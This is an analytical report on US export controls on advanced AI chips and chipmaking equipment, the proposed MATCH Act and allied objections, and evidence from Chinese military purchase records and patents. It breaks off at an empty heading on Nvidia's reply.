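Until January 2026, an application to sell Nvidia's H200 to a Chinese customer would have faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, and BIS seems to have set both limits just above those figures. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, far exceeds the TPP limit.

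Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how the change affects the gap between the best chip Nvidia can sell to China and the best on sale in the United States. Under the previous rules, the best chip Nvidia could sell to China was the H20. The B300, the best chip on sale in the United States at the end of 2025, had a TPP 23.6 times as high. With the H200 allowed, the ratio falls to 3.54, the same as under the original 2022 test. These ratios compare peak scores, and the lower one assumes that BIS grants the licences.

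To get this review, the exporter must satisfy several conditions, two of which concern supply. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped to American customers since the chip's launch. If American customers have received a million H200s, up to 500,000 can go to China and Macau. A chip designed only for China, as the H800 was, can't qualify because it has no American sales. The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay any American order for any of its advanced chips, or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users. Because manufacturers are short of capacity, a strict official could refuse almost every application on this ground, while a lenient one could cite the words "taking into account normal lead times" and approve the same applications.

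An independent laboratory must check every shipment, though it may test a sample of the chips. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and hold no stake in any party to the sale. It confirms the TPP, the memory and the link speed, so that a faster chip can't be exported as an H200.

The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, a weapons programme or a firm on the Entity List, and that no such party will get remote access to them. The Chinese buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, it may not let the PLA use a model trained on the chips, and neither it nor its customers may give the trained weights to anyone the exporter has not disclosed to BIS.

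These last conditions directly address civilian companies training models that the PLA then uses, but they apply only when the chips' owner rents them out. Under their wording, a Chinese company that buys H200s for its own use, trains a model and publishes the weights would not breach them. Even where they apply, it's hard to see how BIS would detect a breach inside China.

The rule does not mention the 25% that the US government takes from these sales. Trump had announced it as a share of the proceeds, but in January the administration imposed it as an import tariff. It can do this because the easier review is open only to exports from the United States, where the testing also takes place. The chips therefore travel from Taiwan to the United States, which charges the tariff as they enter, and then to China. The administration probably chose this method because the US Constitution forbids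 taxes on exports.

Shipments directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, and so do sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A Chinese company may therefore be able to buy H200s for a data centre in Beijing, where American officials have little chance of inspecting them, but will probably not get them for one in Frankfurt. BIS expected the January rule to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year.

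### November 2026: renting counts too

A customer barred from buying Nvidia's H200s could still rent access to them. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that data centres could therefore serve customers that the export rules barred from receiving the chips.

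The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November by attaching a new condition to the chips, without redefining renting as an export. (The text uses the term "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence".) Anyone who ships or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau reviews these applications case by case.

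"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total TPP, which takes 758 H200s, or about 95 servers. A B300 has a TPP of about 56,000, so 215 are enough. The number of chips needed will keep falling as chips improve unless BIS raises the threshold.

Even 757 H200s may be enough to worry about. At the speeds assumed earlier for the H100, which match the H200's, they would take about four years to train Llama 3.1 405B. But DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which 757 H200s could do in about five months. V3 is two years old and well behind the best models. The threshold probably keeps Chinese companies from renting enough chips in one place to train a leading model, but still lets them train smaller ones.

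Renting from two sites of the same operator doesn't avoid the rule if they are "linked", which Morrison Foerster describe as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A data centre that buys its chips for European customers needs a licence once it begins to serve Chinese ones above the threshold, even if it was not a party to the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule either, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content doesn't apply.

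Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's assertions about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable, so operators who believed they were within the law may well challenge them.

One large exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show a user. These need no licence because BIS does not see the same national-security threat in them. The exemption benefits Chinese social media and shopping companies. It also means that an operator has to know what its customer is running, because the same chips could just as well train a language model.

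The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Sales to companies with an American parent don't need a licence if the exporter reports them. BIS can add more countries, and has said that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

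For the H200, the position in early December 2026 is as follows, assuming that the buyer is not on the Entity List.

| Who receives the H200s | Licence needed? | How BIS treats an application |
|---|---|---|
| Company in Beijing, shipped from the United States | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter meets the January conditions |
| Same company, shipped straight from Taiwan | Yes | Presumption of denial |
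| Same company's subsidiary in Germany | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| PLA laboratory | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| German company, for its own use | No | – |
| German data centre that rents 758 or more to Chinese companies | Yes | Case by case |
| Malaysian company | Yes, since 19 November | – |
| American company in Malaysia, for its own use | No, but the exporter must report | – |

The November rule also affects foundries. A chip designer that can't buy an AI chip might order its own from TSMC or Samsung, and the foundry may have trouble telling what the design is for. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this by requiring foundries to presume that any processor or other logic chip they make at the "16/14 nanometre" level or finer is a 3A090.a data-centre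 chip, unless they can show otherwise.

*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, describes three ways to overcome the presumption. The designer could hold approved or authorised status with the US government. Otherwise, the foundry could verify the chip itself, or an approved packaging company could confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). Small designers without approved status mostly relied on the last two. There are 24 approved packagers worldwide, six of them South Korean.

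Since 19 November, only the first way has been open to designers that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five newly added countries. This restriction is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in South-East Asia and ordering AI chips from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry in pieces small enough to stay within the transistor limit. An honest designer in Singapore now needs US government approval before a South Korean foundry can make its chip without a licence, and Korean firms worry that they will lose orders.

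BIS used the same document to formally repeal most of the Diffusion Rule. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and a control on the weights of AI models. It kept an exception for companies that manufacture AI chips and, more importantly, the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. The Biden administration wrote that scope for a system in which almost every country needed licences, and the Trump administration has kept it although most US allies do not need them.

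## Why do controls on chipmaking equipment depend on allies?

The rules on AI chips limit what China can buy, but they would matter much less if China could make equally good chips at home. To do that, it needs chipmaking equipment, and the best equipment comes from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Controls on equipment are therefore more fundamental than controls on chips. They are also harder for the United States to impose alone, because no American company makes the most important machines and Japanese firms compete with American ones in much of the rest of the equipment market.

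One machine can matter more than a large shipment of chips. Suppose a lithography machine exposes 250 wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips) an hour and runs 70% of the time, making about 1.5 million exposures a year. If each wafer needs 40 exposures and yields 30 working AI chips, the machine can handle more than a million chips a year, and it will last for many years. A real factory also needs hundreds of other machines and may lose far more chips to defects. Still, a government that withholds chips but sells the machine undoes most of the effect of withholding them.

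### The machines

A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers. For each layer, it lays down a thin film, prints a pattern on it with light, etches away the material the pattern leaves uncovered, and checks the result.

| Machine | What it does | Main makers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Prints the finest patterns, with extreme-ultraviolet light | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Prints coarser patterns, with deep-ultraviolet light through water | ASML; Nikon (Japan) |
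| Deposition | Lays down thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research (United States); Tokyo Electron (Japan); ASM International (Netherlands) |
| Etching | Removes material | Lam Research, Applied Materials; Tokyo Electron |
| Inspection | Finds defects and measures alignment | KLA (United States); Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec (Japan) |

Three of the six largest toolmakers listed in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* are American: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. But if the United States stops Lam from selling an etching machine to a Chinese factory, the factory can ask the Japanese company Tokyo Electron for a similar one. No American company sells advanced lithography machines, so the United States can't block their sale by restricting its own toolmakers.

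How fine a line a lithography machine can print depends on its light and its lens:

smallest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k is a factor that engineers can reduce to about 0.3. An immersion DUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the water lets its lens reach an aperture of 1.35. Its finest lines are therefore 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 43 nanometres wide. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with a smaller aperture of 0.33, the finest lines are about 12 nanometres wide.

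The finest lines on a "7-nanometre" chip are around 20 nanometres wide (the name is a marketing label). EUV machines can print lines this fine easily, but a DUV machine can't do it in a single exposure. Instead, a factory can use DUV to print every second line, etch those, and then print the lines in between. Engineers call this multiple patterning, and with enough passes an older machine can produce quite advanced chips. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made this way, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+.

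Making chips with repeated passes is expensive. Each extra pass takes machine time, requires more deposition and etching, and adds another chance of spoiling the wafer. If every pass ruins 3% of the chips, 74% survive when ten layers take one pass each, but only 30% survive when each layer takes four. The passes must also line up to within a nanometre or two. Engineers call the alignment error "overlay", and regulators use it to separate more dangerous immersion DUV machines from less dangerous ones.

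### What the United States restricts

Washington began with EUV, where it needed only one ally. In 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from delivering an EUV machine to SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer. China has never received one, and its factories turned to DUV machines instead. IO+ reports that they spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that China is now thought to be running more than 300.

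In December 2020 BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, but refused it only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. This left out most machines that can make advanced chips, because they can also make older ones.

Under the October 2022 rules, BIS required a licence to send certain listed machines anywhere in China. It also required a licence for any item under its regulations, even a spare valve, if the seller knew it would go to a factory there making advanced chips. BIS defined these as processors at the 16/14-nanometre level or finer, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or finer, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. The rules also barred "US persons" (American companies, citizens and permanent residents) from helping such factories without a licence, even if they handled only foreign goods.

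The limit on US persons had a quick effect because toolmakers keep engineers inside their customers' factories. American firms reportedly began withdrawing staff from Chinese plants within days. A year later BIS exempted Americans who work for companies based in allied countries, so the restriction now falls mainly on American toolmakers.

In December 2024 BIS added 24 types of equipment and three types of software to its controls. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which a Chinese chip designer needs even if a Chinese factory can make the processor. The restriction applies to memory with a bandwidth above two gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which every high-bandwidth memory stack in production at the time exceeded.

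The same package applied the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to goods made abroad with American technology, to foreign chipmaking machines bound for China. BIS then exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which had generally adopted comparable controls or were likely to. The United States could therefore have claimed control over ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in 2024, but chose to leave them to the Dutch and Japanese governments. South Korea got no exemption, so the US rule on memory binds Samsung and SK Hynix directly.

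ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis from mid-2026, finds no substantive update to the US equipment controls since then.

### What the Dutch and Japanese agreed to

After October 2022, American toolmakers lost business that their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still accept, so the Biden administration pressed both governments to follow. Officials from the three countries reportedly agreed on the outline of a deal in Washington on 27 January 2023. They published no text, and each government then wrote its own rules.

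Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023. They require a licence for 23 types of equipment, including eleven for deposition, four for lithography and three for etching, with simpler procedures for exports to 42 friendly destinations. The Dutch rules followed on 1 September and covered some deposition machines and the immersion DUV machines with the most precise overlay, 1.5 nanometres or better. Neither government named China, but it was widely understood to be the target.

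In October 2023 BIS set its own threshold at 2.4 nanometres, which covered two older ASML models that the Dutch did not control. It claimed authority over those machines if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. The Dutch government regained the right to license both models in September 2024 by adopting the American threshold and adding them to its own list, and ASML went back to applying to The Hague. In April 2025 the Dutch added some measuring and inspection machines to the list.

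The Dutch and Japanese rules remain narrower than the American ones in two ways. They restrict mainly listed machines, while the US also restricts whole factories, so a plant that no American firm may supply can still buy parts and older machines that need no Dutch or Japanese licence. They also have no counterpart to the American limit on US persons. The Office of Nebraska Republican Senator Ricketts (2026) argues that these differences lead to backfilling, in which allied companies supply what American ones may not.

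The biggest difference between US and allied controls is in servicing. ChinaTalk reports that the Netherlands and Japan both let their companies maintain machines in Chinese factories, even types they would no longer license for sale. American toolmakers are barred from doing this at factories making advanced chips. Servicing can bring in up to 25% of a toolmaker's income, so American firms object on commercial as well as security grounds.

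A ban on servicing might do more than a ban on new sales, because China already has so many DUV machines. These machines need constant calibration and new parts. Some experts ChinaTalk cites think that if foreign support stopped, all the DUV machines in China's advanced factories would stop working within a year, though ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful.

 

The engineers who service the machines are mostly Chinese, often employed by local subcontractors, and would still be in China if ASML left. Unauthorised dealers already sell many of the parts. Chinese etching and deposition machines are close to good enough to replace the foreign ones, although China could not build enough of them quickly. But if a DUV lithography machine broke down for good, China would have no comparable replacement, so a servicing ban would depend above all on the Netherlands.

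### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026. The bill is meant to make allied controls as strict as American ones, by agreement if possible.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced, would give US officials 60 days from enactment to list the most important Chinese factories and the machines that China cannot make in volume to the standard of the market leader. They would immediately ask allied governments to block sales of those machines anywhere in China and all supplies and servicing to the listed factories. After 150 days, they would have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had done so. BIS would have to extend US control to the machines of any country that had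 not.

The list would have to include every immersion DUV machine, whatever its overlay. It would also include tools for making the vertical connections in stacked memory, which are directly relevant to China's attempts to produce high-bandwidth memory. Factories in China that foreign companies already own and run would be exempt.

The bill covers whole companies as well as individual plants. It applies to any factory belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, even one that makes only older types of chips. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports the lawmakers' concern that these companies could buy machines for an older factory and later move them to an advanced one.

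The US claims authority over probably every modern chipmaking machine in the world, including those made abroad. It could control a foreign machine that has any controlled American content, or one that contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology.

The House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, soon softened the text. His April rewrite for the Foreign Affairs Committee, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gave allies more time. He kept most of those changes in the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which he offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill.

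| | As introduced, April | Amendment to the defence bill, June |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Applications to sell listed machines | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at the listed factories | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Huawei and Hua Hong named as companies | Yes | No |
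| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Under both versions, the United States could lift its control over a country's machines once that country had adopted matching rules. It would have to reimpose the control within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened those rules, and the June text counts lenient licensing as weakening. The Dutch government could keep issuing ASML's licences, but it would lose most of its discretion over them.

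The June text also bars officials from granting an extension that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies. The bill is therefore meant to protect American toolmakers from allied competition as well as to slow China.

The MATCH Act has its best chance of passing as part of the defence bill, because Congress passes one every year. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported in July that senators planned to include the act in their version. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

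On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included a version of the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote that week. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told them the text was softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in several advanced tools that China can now buy. Their report does not give the deadline for allies. Other press reports in late November and early December still gave 150 days, although the sponsor's own amendments had specified 240.

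The measure would become law only if both houses and the president approved the defence bill. Earlier that day, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) had reported Democratic senator Ruben Gallego's warning that the MATCH Act was too broad and might be delayed until the following year.

### The objections from Europe

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States determining export policy for Dutch companies. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, raised this objection in parliament on 26 November. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) adds that the Dutch are coordinating their response with the Commission and with the French and German governments. If Congress passed the bill, the Dutch would ask the US government not to apply its restrictions. Sjoerdsma planned to argue against the bill in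 Washington on 9 and 10 December.

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said on 30 November that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." People's Daily Online quoted him in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The outlet belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which has an interest in the dispute. When the EU complained to the White House, the White House replied that the MATCH Act was Congress's initiative, according to a European official cited in a Taiwanese news report, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

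The sponsors answer that the bill puts diplomacy first. Senator Andy Kim, a Democratic sponsor, said in a statement quoted by Manufacturing Dive that it "reinforces using diplomacy" to build a unified approach. ChinaTalk notes that Washington has negotiated with both governments for years without closing the servicing gap. That is a fair reason for impatience, but it doesn't answer the Dutch objection, because if Washington will impose its terms after a fixed number of days, the negotiation isn't really about whether to accept them.

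ASML argues that a ban would backfire by speeding up China's development of its own machines, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology report. John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor who chairs the House China committee, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market anyway. CSIS offers him some support, reporting that China set targets in 2015, well before the modern controls, to make its own immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. But CSIS also reports that YMTC assigned more than 800 people to replacing American suppliers in 2019 because it feared US controls, when no significant ones yet applied to it. So the threat of controls does make Chinese companies want domestic machines more, though it doesn't follow that they can build lithography machines.

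ASML also has a lot of money at stake, since China accounts for about 20% of its sales. IO+ puts the service revenue at risk at $1 billion to $1.5 billion and total Chinese sales at up to $9 billion. 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the bill would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. That is about half of China's share of sales, perhaps because ASML could still sell China older machines that don't use immersion and factories elsewhere would buy some of the machines China no longer could.

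Critics in the Netherlands point out that Washington is asking ASML to give up Chinese customers while letting Nvidia sell them H200 chips and taking a quarter of the proceeds. Their objection is hard to dismiss, because selling China finished chips undermines the aim of limiting its computing power more directly than repairing old machines does. The December defence bill would do a little to address the complaint. McGuire says the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, and it would give Congress some power over other advanced chip exports.

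ASML could also be unable to obey both the American and Chinese governments. China issued regulations on 7 April 2026 that allow countermeasures against what it considers unlawful foreign jurisdiction, and IO+ reports that companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions could face heavy penalties under new Chinese decrees. If ASML stopped servicing a machine under an existing contract because of an American order, it might be breaking Chinese law.

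Washington has failed before to impose controls over its allies' objections. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act would cause less trouble because the pipeline concerned Europe's energy supply, while the bill threatens only particular companies. This understates the stakes for the Dutch, since ASML is Europe's largest technology company and some critics consider it Europe's strongest source of geopolitical influence.

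The United States has a stronger hold over ASML than it had over the pipeline builders. ASML's light sources come from Cymer, a subsidiary in San Diego, and ASML could not replace them soon. But each time Washington uses that dependence, European and Japanese toolmakers have more reason to design American parts out of their machines. This would be extremely difficult under the MATCH Act, because a single ordinary chip made with American technology could bring a whole machine under US control.

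## What do Chinese military purchase records show?

Controls on chips and chipmaking machines make sense as military policy only if the PLA wants the items they block. Much of the public evidence of what it wants comes from its own purchase notices, since it buys a good deal of its ordinary equipment openly. A unit that wants servers or software posts a notice online, companies bid, and the unit may later announce a winner. Researchers outside China have collected thousands of these notices.

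A request shows only that someone in the PLA wanted a product and thought a supplier might be able to get it. An award is better evidence that the PLA got the product, because a supplier has promised to deliver it. Chinese law also requires public buyers to check that the winner can fulfil the order, as Baptista notes in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters investigation. Patents are better still in one respect, because military researchers who describe training a system on a particular chip probably had access to it.

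### What the PLA asks for

In its 2022 study *Silicon Twist*, CSET examined 24 public contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. It could identify 97 individual AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies (Nvidia, Intel, Microsemi and Xilinx, now part of AMD). It found no orders for high-end AI chips from Huawei or other Chinese designers. The sample is tiny and two years older than the AI chip controls, but it is a useful baseline because it shows what military buyers chose when American chips were easy to get.

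The later studies are much larger. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select these from a larger set, translated them with the model, and read a large subset themselves. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes virtual-reality equipment and data storage. One PLA unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for computing power to go with projects that map the ocean and its background noise, which would help find submarines.

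CSET left most requests for semiconductors to a later study, so the 9,000 documents indicate what the PLA wants to do with AI but can't be used to count chips. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Outsiders can't easily check the work because the notices are no longer online and CSET withheld its citations due to the documents' sensitivity.

In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick reported hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, some for export-controlled chips and some not. The May 2025 order for sixteen H100s is one of these. In July 2025, another PLA buyer asked for a server with Nvidia H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which McFaul and Bresnick think could help model weapons.

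In July 2024 a PLA unit tried to rent computing power. It wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, or about six weeks on 10,000 processor cores, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. The V100 dates from 2017 and is about 40% as fast as the A100. The unit would accept either chip, so it was not trying to train a leading AI model. It probably had scientific calculations to run and wanted hardware that worked with its existing software.

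The most detailed attempt to trace the suppliers comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) draws on more than 3,800 military and government records and maps a network of 374 companies, including state-owned enterprises, commercial middlemen and shell companies. According to The Wire China's account of the same research, *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026), PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or the A800.

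Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but "did not stop Chinese military access" to advanced American computing power. The Wire China notes that the records do not establish whether controlled chips ever reached the military. This more cautious reading is the right one for the 540 requests. They also cover the years before October 2022, when a Chinese reseller could import an A100 without a licence, so they can't all be attempts to evade the AI chip controls. And a unit that failed to get its chips may well have asked again, so a successful control could increase the number of requests.

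Two cases are more concrete. In late 2022 a PLA signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a construction contract worth 2.56 million yuan ($354,000) that also called for four Nvidia workstations. A search for chip purchases would probably miss a construction contract. In the same year Sitonholy, a Chinese company that was then an "elite partner" of Nvidia, won a 780,000-yuan contract to supply processors to a PLA cyber unit in Guangdong. No record confirms that it delivered them. But in 2024 the Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation, so American officials evidently believed it was a real supplier.

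### Signs that some chips arrive

The best recent evidence of actual purchases concerns Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Baptista found that it bought two Nvidia H200s from a little-known Chinese supplier in October 2026, after signing five contracts earlier that year to rent Nvidia chips.

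| What the university obtained in 2026 | Chips | Price (yuan) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase by the management school, October | 2 H200s | 874,700 | Not reported |
| Two seven-month rentals by the cybersecurity school, January | 8 H200s each | 441,700 and 441,000 | Adapting and training AI models |
| Rented servers | 8 A100s and 8 A800s | Not reported | Not reported |
| Computing services for another institute, April | At least 24 A100s | 375,000 | Simulating structures and fluid flow |

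These contracts total 58 chips, a small but still useful number. Under the assumptions used earlier for the H100, eight H200s could adapt a 70-billion-parameter model to a billion tokens of new text in about a day and a half. The cybersecurity school could do this about 140 times in seven months.

The prices help explain why the university mostly rents. It paid about 437,000 yuan ($61,500) for each H200 it bought, but about 7,900 yuan a month for each one it rented. At that rate, buying a chip costs as much as renting it for about four and a half years.

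Baptista found little in the records about where the chips came from or where the rented servers were. BIS only began to consider H200 sales to China in January 2026, the month the cybersecurity school signed its contracts, so unless those sixteen chips were in a data centre abroad, they almost certainly entered China without a licence. The two chips bought in October could have first entered China lawfully. Stan (2026) reports in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips of the H200's generation in China in the third quarter, though it has since stopped shipping them. If a licensed buyer's chips ended up at Northwestern Polytechnical, the safeguards in the January rule failed within months.

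It is less clear that any of these purchases were for military use. A management school bought the two H200s, and it could well have wanted them for research on logistics or finance. Simulations of fluid flow help engineers design missiles, but also bridges and airliners. Counting every chip at a defence university as a PLA chip would overstate what the PLA has, but ignoring those chips would miss much of the research on which Chinese weapons depend.

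The same difficulty affects C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. Its examples include a hospital's AI platform at Peking University, where the concern is the university's "indirect ties" to the defence industry, and a tender, not yet awarded, for the remote control of a container terminal. The fact sheet makes a good case that restricted chips are on sale across China, but a weaker one that the military benefits.

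Even a published award can be hard to interpret. In June 2026 a supercomputing centre in Jinan, on the Entity List since 2021, announced that it was spending 148,500 yuan ($22,000) on "one batch" of Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) does not establish how many of each were in the batch, though at that price there can't have been many, or whether the cards were the standard version, which needs a licence for China, or one that Nvidia makes for the Chinese market. The notice also gave the brand as Yixin, which belongs to the Chinese supplier. Costello says that American processors are frequently disguised like this inside "domestic" servers, so some purchases that look Chinese may include American chips.

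The purchase records can be checked against patent applications. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed two years of applications from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons", a group of universities, including Northwestern Polytechnical, with a history of defence research. It found 35 that mentioned using Nvidia A100s and 15 AI-related ones that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. As recently as June 2025, the PLA Rocket Force's engineering university applied for a patent on a system, trained on A100s, that detects targets in satellite or aerial images.

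So military researchers do use American chips. Reuters could not determine when they got them, and some of these patents may reflect stockpiles from before the controls, since an A100 bought in 2021 still works. The patents also describe university research, and inventors do not have to show that any PLA unit has used the result.

### Chinese civilian models in military use

The evidence that the PLA wants civilian AI models is more consistent. McFaul and Bresnick found requests to use models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other companies. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract information from documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another buyer wanted DeepSeek in a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted it for propaganda and "psychological attack".

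In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province requested a cyber range, a closed network on which people practise attacks and defence. The range had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The request is evidence of training rather than of a real attack, but a unit that practises with AI presumably intends to use it outside the range.

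Other researchers saw the same preference for DeepSeek. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that involved DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Cheung and Lau (2025) counted dozens of documents from a six-month period that explicitly called for DeepSeek-based tools. Private companies won most of the contracts. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou had found a similar pattern across military AI in general, where nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won contracts had no declared state ownership.

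DeepSeek was still a very small part of what the PLA bought in public, since it appeared in only dozens of documents. Cheung and Lau note that the PLA's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. Most of those are presumably for food, building work and spare parts, so the proportion is weak evidence about AI.

There is also little evidence of how well the models perform. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the comparison is unrealistic because planners would never examine 10,000 scenarios one by one. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms company, unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it says can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres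 an hour. The unveiling is better evidence than a tender, but it does not show that the army relies on the vehicle.

Some PLA researchers also have doubts. Cheung and Lau cite military experts who consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones. The experts thought V3 was better suited to the job but found that it sometimes gave risky tactical answers, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other Chinese defence researchers complained of erratic response times and of tests too small to support firm conclusions.

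Huawei's chips often appear alongside DeepSeek's models. Shanxi 100 Trust, one of the biggest winners of PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools, is a private company that builds its systems mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. Its defence contracts for AI hardware are worth tens of millions of yuan, according to Cheung and Lau. That is probably more than the 12 million yuan that all the universities and institutes in the C4ADS study spent on restricted American chips. Cheung told Reuters that the PLA was increasingly turning to contractors who say they use only Chinese hardware. Reuters also found Huawei chips in PLA purchase notices and patents, but could not confirm this trend.

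If Cheung is right, the PLA has changed a great deal since 2020, when CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. But using Huawei's chips does not make the PLA independent of American ones, because DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia hardware. An American chip can therefore contribute to a Chinese weapon without appearing in a military purchase record.

### Nvidia's reply

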